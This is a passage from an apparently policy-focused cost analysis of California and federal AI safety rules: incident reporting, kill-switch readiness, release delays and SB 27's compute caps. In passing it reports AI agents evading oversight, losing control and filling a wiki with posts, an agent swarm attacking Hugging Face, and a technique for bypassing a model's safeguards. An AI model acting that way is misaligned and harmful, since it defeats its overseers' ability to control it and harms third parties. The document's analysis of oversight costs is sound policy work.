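| Model reports, high case | $0.40 million | $0.40 million | $0 |
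| Investigation and monitoring, high case | $56.57 million | $54.91 million | $1.66 million |

The incremental cost is between about $60,000 and $3 million a year. Company A earns $3 million in about 23 minutes.

The weakest assumption is that Company A would have done nearly all of the monitoring without a legal requirement. OpenAI extended its monitoring only after a public scandal, and several of its cases went unnoticed for months before that. If a law had forced Company A to build half of its monitoring team, that would add $2.5 million to $20 million a year. No enacted state law sets a minimum for monitoring, so current state laws don't impose this cost, though a stricter one might.

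### Where reporting breaks down

Unclear or narrow definitions are the most basic problem. The EU's Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that none of these categories cleanly fits an incident in which OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with posts. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like an ordinary security incident, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Each unclear case takes up lawyers' time, even if the company files nothing.

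A broader definition would catch more of these events but could lead companies to report too much. If a filing cost $6,650 and failing to file a required report always brought a $1 million fine, a company that considered only these two sums would report any event with more than a 0.7% chance of meeting the definition. The state would then have to read those reports. CISA expected the government to spend $5,700 per cyber report, almost as much as the companies. California has yet to settle how it will sort the reports, and Ziosi also warns that it must get enough information about serious incidents. Those two aims conflict, since the easiest way to avoid missing a serious incident is to ask for more reports than the staff can study.

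Duplicate filings raise costs without producing new information. One incident may need a report in each of the three states and another in Europe. The second filing should cost less than the first because the facts are the same, but the definitions, forms and deadlines differ. Under CISA's rule, an organization that already reports to another federal agency could skip the CISA report if the two agencies have an agreement to share information, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies*. A similar arrangement between AI regulators would remove some of the duplication.

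Reports can also arrive too late to help anyone, even if the company meets every deadline. The payment from the cryptocurrency wallet took place on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI discovered it in September. It was one of four cases from June that OpenAI published in mid-October, and OpenAI learned of two of the others only in August or September. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report months after the event without breaking the rule. A shorter deadline would not make companies discover incidents sooner. Requiring better monitoring would, but it would cost far more than the reports do.

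A simpler weakness of regular disclosure is that companies may not publish what they promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is correct, the cost of writing was probably not the obstacle, as with the late model cards of 2025. OpenAI may have lacked time to finish the underlying work, or been reluctant to publish the conclusions.

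Fear of litigation may discourage companies from investigating incidents thoroughly or writing down what they find. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the start of October 2026, while the company was disclosing more incidents (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued on 16 November, and the attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed poor security practices (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI has also had to deny that its lawyers discouraged an investigation of another incident (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*).

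The lawsuit followed an attack on another company, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would have been safer keeping quiet. Still, other developers will have noticed that a detailed account of their own mistakes could become evidence against them. They may respond by having lawyers supervise every investigation, which would make investigations slower and more expensive. CISA's proposed rule would limit this risk by restricting regulators' use of incident reports in investigations and enforcement. The same protection for AI incidents would probably make companies more candid, but it could deprive the state of evidence it needs to act against a careless developer.

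## The cost of being able to shut a model down, and of doing it

A shutdown duty has two costs, which people debating an AI "kill switch" often merge. The first is the yearly expense of building and rehearsing the ability to stop a model, which is probably a few million dollars for a large developer, and perhaps more than $20 million. The second is the lost revenue and disruption when a developer stops a model. Shutting down all its models could cost a large developer more than $100 million a day.

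No enacted state law requires a developer to be able to shut its models down. SB 1047 would have required this, and both Congress and California took up the idea again in 2026.

### What SB 1047 meant by full shutdown

As it stood in June 2024, SB 1047 would have barred developers from training a model until they had the ability to shut it down (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). The shutdown would have had to cover the original model and any derivatives under the developer's control. Derivatives included exact copies, copies connected to new tools, and copies fine-tuned (trained further on new data) with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions under which it would order a shutdown.

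The June version also applied to companies that rented out large computing clusters. They had to be able to cut off any resources a customer was using to train a model covered by the bill. The attorney general could ask a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Amendments narrowed the shutdown duty. The bill introduced in February 2024 covered all copies and derivatives on computers in a person's custody, control or possession, and did not make clear which person it meant. By June it covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them, and the version that passed in August applied the same limit to the original model. The final text also required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. As CIO Dive reported, it treated organizations that spent more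 than $10 million fine-tuning a model as developers. Responsibility for shutting down a heavily modified copy would therefore have passed to the company that modified it.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, objected that they could not comply. Once thousands of people have copies of a model, its developer cannot shut them down. If the law had required developers to stop every copy, they would have had to keep their weights private or build in an off switch that users could not remove.

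The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the duty covered only models the developers controlled, and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The definition supports that reply. A company that published its weights would have had to be able to stop its own training runs and hosted service, but not copies that others had downloaded.

SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models took account of derivatives, including copies outside the developer's control. An open-weight developer would have had to judge before release what strangers might do with a model it could not later withdraw. That would have been a serious burden, but it came from the release ban. The shutdown duty would have cost open-weight developers no more than their competitors, and possibly less, but it would also have protected the public least from the models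 that are hardest to recall.

### From the veto to AB 1

According to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. SB 53 left out the shutdown duty.

If a large developer promises in its framework to withdraw a dangerous model, SB 53 requires it to keep that promise. But a $1 million fine would hardly influence a company that stood to lose a day's revenue by withdrawing the model.

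Newsom changed his position after the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026. In September he asked state agencies how California could require a kill switch (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The agencies' recommendations, released on 18 November, include independently verified plans for containing risks and a state power to order an immediate shutdown (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). The state could use that power when a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, 2026).

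AB 1 followed on 7 December. Mowshowitz writes that it and a companion bill implement the recommendations and in some places go further. AB 1's emergency-shutdown provision would let Cal OES issue emergency orders. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says the office could use them to contain a critical safety incident or to make a developer disclose information about one.

The bill would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like those of summer 2026. Developers would have to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. To meet the one-hour deadline, a developer would need qualified staff on call at all times, and the same people could handle a shutdown order. Lawmakers said the December package would ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark'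 AI bills* (2026).

SB 1047 mostly left the decision to shut a model down to the developer, though a court could also order it. Under AB 1, an emergency agency could order a shutdown, probably much faster than a court could. The developer would no longer control when a shutdown started or how long it lasted, so more of the likely cost would come from the shutdown itself and less from maintaining the ability to carry one out.

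The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm. This power would apply in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The option to throttle could make an order much less costly, because halving a model's traffic would cost the developer roughly half as much revenue as stopping it.

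### What readiness takes

A developer that wants to stop a model quickly needs at least five things:

- An inventory of running copies. The model may be running on the developer's own machines, on several cloud providers' machines, in unreleased test versions and inside automated research systems.
- Authority to decide. Someone must be able to order a shutdown at three in the morning, and everyone else must know who that is.
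- Access revocation. Staff must be able to cancel the credentials of customers, employees and outside testers, and stop tasks already under way.
- A fallback for customers. This is usually an older model, with advance notice of how its behavior will differ.
- Drills. Written plans tend to be out of date, and staff find this out only by trying them.

Because AI agents have sometimes evaded oversight, these controls must also work without the model's cooperation.

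Cloud operators already maintain, for ordinary business reasons, most of what they would need to shut a model down. They track which machines run which jobs, cancel stolen credentials, keep engineers on call and rehearse their response to equipment failures. An AI developer that sells access to its models needs the same systems to bill customers and retire old versions.

Developers have some fallbacks too. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with safeguards that sent queries on some sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Sending every query to the older model would be a much larger version of this arrangement, but it might not need many extra chips, because stopping the new model would free the chips that ran it.

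Cloud operators mostly practice keeping a service running. Their systems automatically restart whatever fails, which is the opposite of what a shutdown requires. A developer would have to adapt those systems and test them separately.

There seems to be no published figure for what it costs an AI developer to be ready to shut a model down, or for a close equivalent in another industry. Companies usually pay for emergency stops and backup systems out of general engineering budgets, where outsiders can't see the cost. It is easier to find out what companies have lost by being unprepared. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in roughly 45 minutes because a faulty program kept sending orders and its staff didn't stop it in time. The risk of such a loss gives a company good reason to pay for a way to shut its systems down, even if no law requires it.

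The estimate for Company A therefore has to start from staff time. It uses the same pay rates as the earlier estimates, and the amounts of work are assumptions.

| Item | Low case | Cost per year | High case | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and access controls | Two engineers at $500,000 | $1.00 million | Ten engineers at $1 million | $10.00 million |
| Staff on call to decide | Ten hours a week at $250 | $0.13 million | Five people at $1 million | $5.00 million |
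| Customer fallback | 1,000 hours at $250 | $0.25 million | Five people at $1 million | $5.00 million |
| Drills | Two a year, 20 people for eight hours at $250 | $0.08 million | 12 a year, 50 people for eight hours at $500 | $2.40 million |
| Outside verification | Five people for five days at $2,000 | $0.05 million | Eight people for 20 days at $4,000 | $0.64 million |
| Total | | $1.51 million | | $23.04 million |

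These figures assume that drills don't interrupt paying customers. Company A earns about $128,000 a minute, so a ten-minute drill that stopped all its traffic would cost up to $1.3 million. A drill on 1% of its traffic would cost about $13,000 and would probably reveal many of the same faults.

### What a day of shutdown costs

Anthropic's $17 billion quarter, on which Company A is based, had 92 days, so a day's revenue is about $185 million. To turn this into a yearly cost, multiply it by the chance of a shutdown and by its length:

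*expected loss = p × d × $185 million × s × k*

Here *p* is the yearly probability of a shutdown that the company would not have chosen on its own, and *d* is the shutdown's length in days. *s* is the share of revenue that comes from the stopped models, and *k* is the share of that revenue the company never recovers. The table sets both *s* and *k* to 100%, as if every model stopped and the company recovered none of the lost revenue.

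| Yearly probability | One day | Seven days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.19 million | $1.3 million | $5.6 million |
| 1% | $1.9 million | $13 million | $56 million |
| 10% | $19 million | $130 million | $555 million |

The largest figure is 3,000 times the smallest, and nobody has enough evidence to rule out either. The result is proportional to each input, so doubling the estimated probability doubles the cost. Long shutdowns are presumably rarer than short ones, but they can account for most of the total. A 5% chance of a one-day shutdown costs $9 million a year on average, while a 0.5% chance of a 30-day shutdown costs $28 million.

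Only shutdowns that the company would not have chosen belong in *p*. If a model were out of control, its developer would almost certainly want to stop it, so a government order would add little to the cost. An order adds cost when a developer wants to keep a dangerous model running, which is a loss lawmakers intend, and when the government is wrong about the danger. For a careful developer, these false alarms are the main risk, so the quality of the government's evidence matters as much as the wording of the law.

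Stopping a training run costs less than stopping a service. Developers save their progress regularly, so they lose little finished work. If a run uses $1 billion of computing power over 100 days, each idle day wastes $10 million, or less if the developer can use the chips for something else. Releasing the model later costs the developer more than the idle chips do.

### Why lost revenue is a poor measure of the loss

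Multiplying the length of a shutdown by daily revenue overstates the developer's loss when customers return. Many can postpone their work and pay for it a few days later. Subscribers may have already paid for the month, though some will ask for refunds. Customers can also switch to one of the developer's older models, and the developer still gets paid.

The same calculation understates the loss if customers leave for good. If 2% of Company A's revenue moved to competitors for a year, A would lose $1.36 billion, more than a week of its total revenue. Most of that would be a transfer to other companies, so it matters much more to A than to society.

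Revenue also doesn't measure customers' losses. A hospital may pay very little for a model that helps its staff sort urgent messages, but a sudden shutdown could delay treatment. A bank that checks payments with a model might have to choose between stopping the payments and letting fraud through. Government offices could miss legal deadlines. If customers lost three dollars for every dollar they would have paid, their losses would come to $555 million a day. These losses would not appear in the developer's accounts, except perhaps as legal claims. SB 1047 addressed this problem by instructing developers to consider critical infrastructure, but it gave them no method for weighing such harm against the danger of leaving the model running.

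### A real withdrawal in June 2026

The best available check is the US government's order against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order relied on export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology, rather than on an AI safety law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance and left its other models running.

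The models had launched only three days earlier (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to watch for security problems and fix them, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

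Anthropic withdrew two models almost overnight, with no shutdown law in force. This supports treating most of the cost of being able to shut a model down as voluntary, at least for a developer that hosts its own models. The shutdown also went further than the order behind it, which was aimed at only some users. Anthropic apparently had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so everyone lost access to the models.

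Most of Anthropic's revenue at the time came from models that stayed available, so the loss was far smaller than its total revenue over the 18 days, which would be $3.3 billion at the third-quarter rate of $185 million a day. If the two new models would have brought in 20% of revenue during that period, and customers moved 80% of that spending to Anthropic's older models, the loss was 4% of the total, or $133 million. Both percentages are guesses, and daily revenue in June was probably below the third-quarter figure.

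Anthropic has not published its actual loss from the withdrawal. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic mentions the June order in its share prospectus and warns that similar actions could cause "significant reputational harm". The company also warns there of "material revenue losses", but in connection with separate government actions in February. Anthropic still earned $17 billion in the quarter that began as the models returned, so the withdrawal seems unlikely to have driven away a large share of its customers.

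Lost revenue doesn't include users' losses in this case either. Mythos 5 was available to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers, who lost their strongest tool for 18 days. They could presumably go back to its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, which would have limited the harm.

Whether the order was a false alarm is disputed. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it found that other public models could discover them too. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the danger, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. California's recommended test would at least require the state to make a more specific case, by showing an imminent danger that the developer cannot or will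 not contain.

### Company A's shutdown line

The enacted state laws add nothing to this cost. For a law like AB 1, the low case assumes that Company A already has the inventory, on-call staff and fallback, so the law adds only the drills and outside verification. The high case assumes that the company already does half of the work on those three items.

The low case for the expected loss assumes a 1% yearly chance of a three-day order, with the same 4% net loss as in the June estimate. The high case assumes a 4% yearly chance, because there has been one such US order in about three years among eight leading developers, or roughly one in 24 company-years. A single event is very weak evidence, and it happened under an existing federal power, so a state law might add less. The high case also assumes that the order lasts 18 days and stops models that earn half of A's revenue, and that A recovers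 only half of the lost revenue.

| | Enacted state laws | Law like AB 1, low case | Law like AB 1, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | $0 | $0.13 million | $13.04 million |
| Expected loss | $0 | $0.22 million | $33.30 million |
| Incremental cost per year | $0 | $0.35 million | $46.34 million |

The high total, which is an average over many years, equals about six hours of Company A's revenue. Most years would have no shutdown, but in a year with a shutdown, A would lose $833 million under the high assumptions. If the order stopped every model and A recovered nothing, A would lose $3.3 billion, and the expected loss would rise to $133 million a year.

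If a good fallback let A keep 80% of the affected revenue instead of 50%, the expected loss in the high case would fall from $33.3 million to $13.3 million a year. The fallback team costs $5 million, so a company that believed these numbers would pay for the team without a law, and its cost would count as voluntary spending.

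## The cost of delay and of limits on development

Delay can cost a frontier developer more than all the staff who do its safety work. Company A spends at most about $106 million a year on testing and takes in about $1.3 billion a week, so if a late model cost it a tenth of its revenue for one week, it would lose more than it spends on testing in a year. A also cannot recover a week in which a competitor had the better model, whereas it can hire more testers when it needs them.

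Many safety duties cause no delay, however. An estimate has to begin with how the duty fits into the developer's schedule.

### When a duty causes delay

After training a model, a developer still has to set prices, write documentation, prepare computing capacity and refine the model's behavior. Tests that run alongside this work delay the release only if they take longer than it does:

*delay = testing time − time needed for other release work*

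A test causes delay only if it takes longer than the work done alongside it, and the delay is the difference between the two. If the other work takes four weeks, a three-week test causes no delay and a six-week test causes a delay of two weeks.

A required wait before release may force a developer to hold a model that is otherwise ready. A law could fix the number of days, or it could forbid release until a regulator approves. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls the second kind "release gate" regulation. Regulators would base their decision on independent tests, and could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training if the results fell short. A developer can plan around a fixed wait of 14 days much more easily than around an approval process of unknown length. None of the enacted state laws requires a fixed wait or a regulator's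 approval before release.

A limit on development, such as a cap on the computing power a company may use for research, slows work on the next model. These delays accumulate, because each late model makes its successor later still. When a rule only delays release, researchers can keep working on the next model while the finished one waits, so four two-week waits in a year make the fourth model two weeks late, not eight.

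### How long testers have had

Outside testers have usually had between a few days and about a month to test a model, judging by the cases that Charnock and colleagues describe. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers of its o3 model less than a week, while testers of GPT-4 two years earlier had six months. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

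There seems to be no public record of how long government institutes have had with each model, or of how often their tests delayed a release. Testing windows of a week or two probably fit within the other release work and cause almost no delay, so they provide little evidence of how much a longer mandatory test would delay releases. If a law gave testers eight weeks and the other release work took four, every release would come four weeks later.

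Developers have accepted longer delays at an earlier stage. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and secure the model's weights, and said no security incident prompted the decision. OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

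It is hard to count these two pauses as voluntary waiting and subtract them from the cost of a mandatory delay, because a company can delay the start of training without agreeing to hold back a finished model.

### What a wait costs Company A

The cost of holding back a finished model has three parts:

*cost of a wait = extra weekly revenue × weeks lost + revenue lost to rivals − revenue merely postponed*

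The first term counts only the extra revenue the new model would bring. Most of its early customers already pay for an older model and keep paying during the wait, so counting all the new model's sales would greatly overstate the loss. The second term covers customers who leave for a competitor and stay there after the release. The third subtracts purchases that customers still make, but a few weeks late.

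No developer seems to publish how much extra revenue a single new model brings in, so the figures below are assumptions. The low case is a one-week delay to a modest upgrade. The high case is a four-week delay to a model that raises A's revenue by 10%. During that delay, customers who provide 0.5% of A's revenue leave, and they stay away for six months.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weekly revenue | $26 million (2% of revenue) | $130 million (10% of revenue) |
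| Weeks lost | 1 | 4 |
| Extra revenue missed | $26 million | $520 million |
| Revenue lost to rivals | $0 | $170 million |
| Revenue merely postponed | $13 million (half) | $104 million (a fifth) |
| Cost per model | $13 million | $586 million |
| Cost for four models a year | $52 million | $2.34 billion |

The high total is 3.4% of A's yearly revenue and the low one is less than 0.1%. Most of the 45-fold gap comes from a fivefold difference in weekly revenue multiplied by a fourfold difference in weeks of delay. Better evidence on either would narrow the range more than any evidence about auditors' fees.

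These are losses of revenue. A loses less profit than revenue if it saves the cost of serving the new model, but it saves little when chips are scarce, because it would be using the same chips to serve the older model.

The estimate for the enacted state laws includes no cost for delay. The most likely cause of a delay would be a model report that isn't ready on release day. Writing the report costs $50,000 to $100,000, while delaying one model by a week would cost A $13 million in the low case and $104 million in the high case, so A would pay for a lot of overtime to finish the report on time.

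By the same weekly figures, A would miss between $156 million and $780 million of extra revenue if it voluntarily delayed a model by six weeks, as Anthropic did. This estimate excludes the other two terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead "at many points", but he gives no amounts.

### California's SB 27

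State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, the same day as AB 1. Apart from a companion bill that would impose a moratorium, SB 27 is the first California bill that would limit how fast companies develop AI. It mainly targets the use of AI to build better AI, which could make progress too fast for anyone to check.

The heaviest duties would fall on a "very large frontier developer". A company qualifies if it spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous 12 months, including computing power and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the bill targets five companies.

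Two limits would begin on 1 April 2027:

- A compute cap. The company could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
- A deployment lag. For a set time after the last change to a model's weights, the company could train the model further, test it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to make materially better training methods.

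SB 27 does not yet set a number for either limit. A cap of 10% would transform the industry and a cap of 90% might change nothing, so any dollar estimate of the bill's cost today would be a guess about which numbers the legislature will choose.

From July 2027, Cal OES could also slow development in other ways or set a minimum share of computing power for safety work. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. The maximum daily penalty for each violation would be $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue that the bill also leaves blank, whichever is greater.

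The company may sell the new model from the first day of the deployment lag, so the formula for a wait does not apply. The cost comes later, through slower research. Anthropic's voluntary version of the lag lasts 14 days, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers hopelessly short. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from critical capability levels, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

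The cap could raise a company's revenue at first, because moving chips from research to serving customers would give it more to sell, provided that customers want the extra capacity and the chips suit the work. But the company had chosen to use those chips for research, so it presumably expected the research to be worth more than the sales. By its own estimate, the cap would cost it the difference between the two. Most of that cost would appear in its accounts only later, if competitors' models overtook its own.

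The cost of one part of SB 27 can be estimated as paperwork. Developers would publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and how they divide their computing power, along with staff surveys. If each report took 83 hours, the official estimate for a quarterly report under the old federal proposal, a year's reports would take about 1,000 hours. At the rates used earlier, that would cost $0.1 million to $0.4 million.

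The cost of limits on development has to be judged differently from the cost of paperwork. Everyone gains if an agency halves the cost of a form, but a company that halves what SB 27's cap costs it has probably also halved the slowdown the bill is meant to cause. Mowshowitz writes of the bill's power to slow progress, "That's the point." The cost of the limits therefore has to be weighed against the danger that slower development would avert.

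### Support for SB 27, and ways around it

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, strongly supports the bill. Lifland and colleagues there think the bill might gain a year or so, "quite optimistically", for safety research and for negotiating wider limits. They favor combining the two mechanisms because the cap slows research at once, while the lag matters more after AI has taken over most of the research. The group advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, and proposed both mechanisms in August, so it is not a neutral judge.

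Lifland and colleagues worry mainly that companies would evade the limits. Models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer are exempt, and training methods keep improving. If the lag were six months, a company could do its research with either a large model that was six months old or a new model just under the threshold. Lifland and colleagues think the new small model would probably already be the better of the two, in which case the lag would slow its research very little. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

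They identify other gaps:

- Spending counts toward the $1 billion threshold only if it goes to models above 10^25 operations, so a company might stay below the line by reclassifying its work.
- A start-up could do AI research with a large developer's newest model, free of both limits, and the results might find their way back to the large developer.
- Each developer could choose how to count its computing power. Companies with several kinds of chips would have the most room to make their research share look small.
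- Nobody would have to verify the reported figures independently until October 2028, 18 months after the cap began.

Closing these gaps would raise SB 27's cost, because companies could no longer use them to avoid the slowdown. Estimates of the bill's costs and benefits should be compared only if they assume the same level of compliance.

Some supporters of tighter rules have doubts about the cap. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would not have done so a year ago, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, backs other parts of SB 27 but worries about capping a fraction of computing power.

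### Who should give up the computing power

If a law requires a company to use more computing power for safety research, the company can take it from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then takes longer to produce better models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan compares these two options in a mathematical model.

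The model covers a period that starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, a developer puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and the period lasts 18 months. A regulator then chooses a different split to make the probability of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, as low as possible. Two limits constrain the choice:

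- A service budget caps what customers may give up. The baseline is 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth.
- A deadline caps the delay of any new capability at 12 months. It stands in for a rival who might otherwise overtake the developer.

The two sources of computing power have different side effects.

| | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
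|---|---|---|
| Arrival of new capabilities | On the original dates | Later |
| What customers lose | Service during the period | Better models for a time, and the chips that research would have released at the end |
| Effect on danger | More safety knowledge | The same, plus more time to learn before each advance, but longer exposure at each level |

Capability research is the cheaper source of computing power when finishing the period would only slightly improve the services customers receive. In the baseline, the threshold is a 34% rise in those services at the end, which corresponds to customers getting 63.5% of all computing power once capability research stops.

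If all the research chips could switch to serving customers, customers' share would rise from 45% to 95%. Each month of delay would then cost them a lot, and they would do better to give up some service during the period. If none of the chips could switch, customers' share would stay at 45%, a delay would cost them little, and research should contribute too. Gan finds evidence for both possibilities in Anthropic's share filing. The company calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool", but warns that it may have infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if they change.

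The cheaper source of computing power also depends on how the developer already divides it. If research takes more than about 64%, taking from research is cheaper even if customers could use every chip freed from it. At least 73% of one frontier developer's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. Gan concludes that such a company should take the computing power from research. That seems plausible, but some of the 73% may be safety work or ordinary internal use, so research's share could be above or below 64%.

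Gan's equation for the pace of research also gives a rough idea of how much SB 27's cap might slow research. Research speed rises with the square root of the computing power it receives, so halving the share of a company's computing power that goes to research cuts its speed by 29%. Growth in total computing power offsets part of that slowdown. With the baseline numbers, a cap that cut that share from 50% to 25% throughout would stretch the 18 months to about 22, and a cap of 10% would stretch them to about 28. A longer delay therefore requires a more than proportional cut in research computing.

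At the baseline budget, a policy that takes computing power only from customers and uses most of it early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. The 75% comes from a scenario written by the AI Futures Project and is not an estimate from data. If the starting probability is 25% instead, the same policy lowers it to 14%.

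The model measures cost only as services that customers lose. It includes a single developer and represents competition only as a deadline, so it cannot show what a limit would cost Company A. It does show that a minimum share for safety research and a cap on capability research impose costs on different people. Under a minimum alone, a company would take the required computing power from whichever other use earned it less, which may not be the use that is less valuable to society.

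### What competitors would gain

The usual objection to slowing down is that other developers would not slow down too. A US company below SB 27's thresholds could catch up while the leaders waited, and so could Chinese developers. Amodei, who favors a slower pace, still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Delay costs the leading American companies less if the same rule applies to all of them. In the high case, A loses $170 million per model to rivals who release while it waits. If they all have to wait equally long, that loss disappears and the cost of four waits falls from $2.34 billion to $1.66 billion. Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that coordinated pacing would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is too strong if a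 new model brings in new spending as well as competitors' customers, because a common wait would delay the new spending for every company.

Companies' behavior suggests they would do more on safety under a common rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the launch of SB 27 that developers largely skip basic safety practices because they "are not willing to risk falling behind" (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Belfield argued in 2024 that a rule could cover the whole frontier by applying to only five to ten companies, since hardly anyone else can afford the largest training runs. Improved training methods weaken this argument, as Belfield acknowledged they would. The 10^25 exemption in SB 27 is an example of this.

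A common rule can affect companies unequally. Two companies under the same percentage cap keep their relative positions, but the one with more chips still does more research. Mowshowitz argues that such bills do not favor the leading laboratories, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would carry burdens that smaller companies would not.

A California law cannot bind Chinese companies, so the argument about them depends on the size of the American lead. Fist told Congress in 2025 that DeepSeek's best models were about eight months behind. In the summer of 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the lead at four to eight months. It also estimated that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and methods. Anthropic adds that democracies have a substantial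 lead in computing power, which would help them speed up again.

Short delays seem tolerable by these figures. A 14-day lag is between 6% and 12% of a four-to-eight-month lead, and a six-week delay is between a sixth and a third of it. Both estimates are somewhat too high if slower American progress also slows China. Delay also matters less if security is weak. If China can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, racing ahead gains little, and time spent securing the weights may lengthen the lead.

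The lead is too short for a long slowdown, however. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity for pacing through international coordination. They concede part of the objection by asking for more than domestic rules.

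An accident could cost more than the delay. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's fear, not a measured risk, but it allows a break-even calculation. Suppose five companies like A all wait before each release, and an accident would cost $200 billion. In the low case, the waits cost the five companies a total of $260 million a year and would break even if they lowered the yearly chance of such an accident by 0.13 percentage points. In the high case, excluding losses to rivals, the waits cost $8.3 billion a year and would have to lower that chance by about four percentage points to break even.

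A one-week wait could plausibly meet the first condition if testers used the time to look for the kind of behavior that led to the Hugging Face attack. The second condition is much harder to meet unless the danger is as high as the AI Futures Project believes. Neither calculation would give a company enough reason to wait on its own, because it would bear the whole cost of its delay but only a fraction of the damage from an accident.

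## The total for a large developer

The enacted state laws add between $0.2 million and $8.5 million a year to Company A's costs. A stricter law that made it wait before each release would cost it between $53 million and $2.4 billion. Waiting accounts for almost all of the difference.

### Adding up the costs

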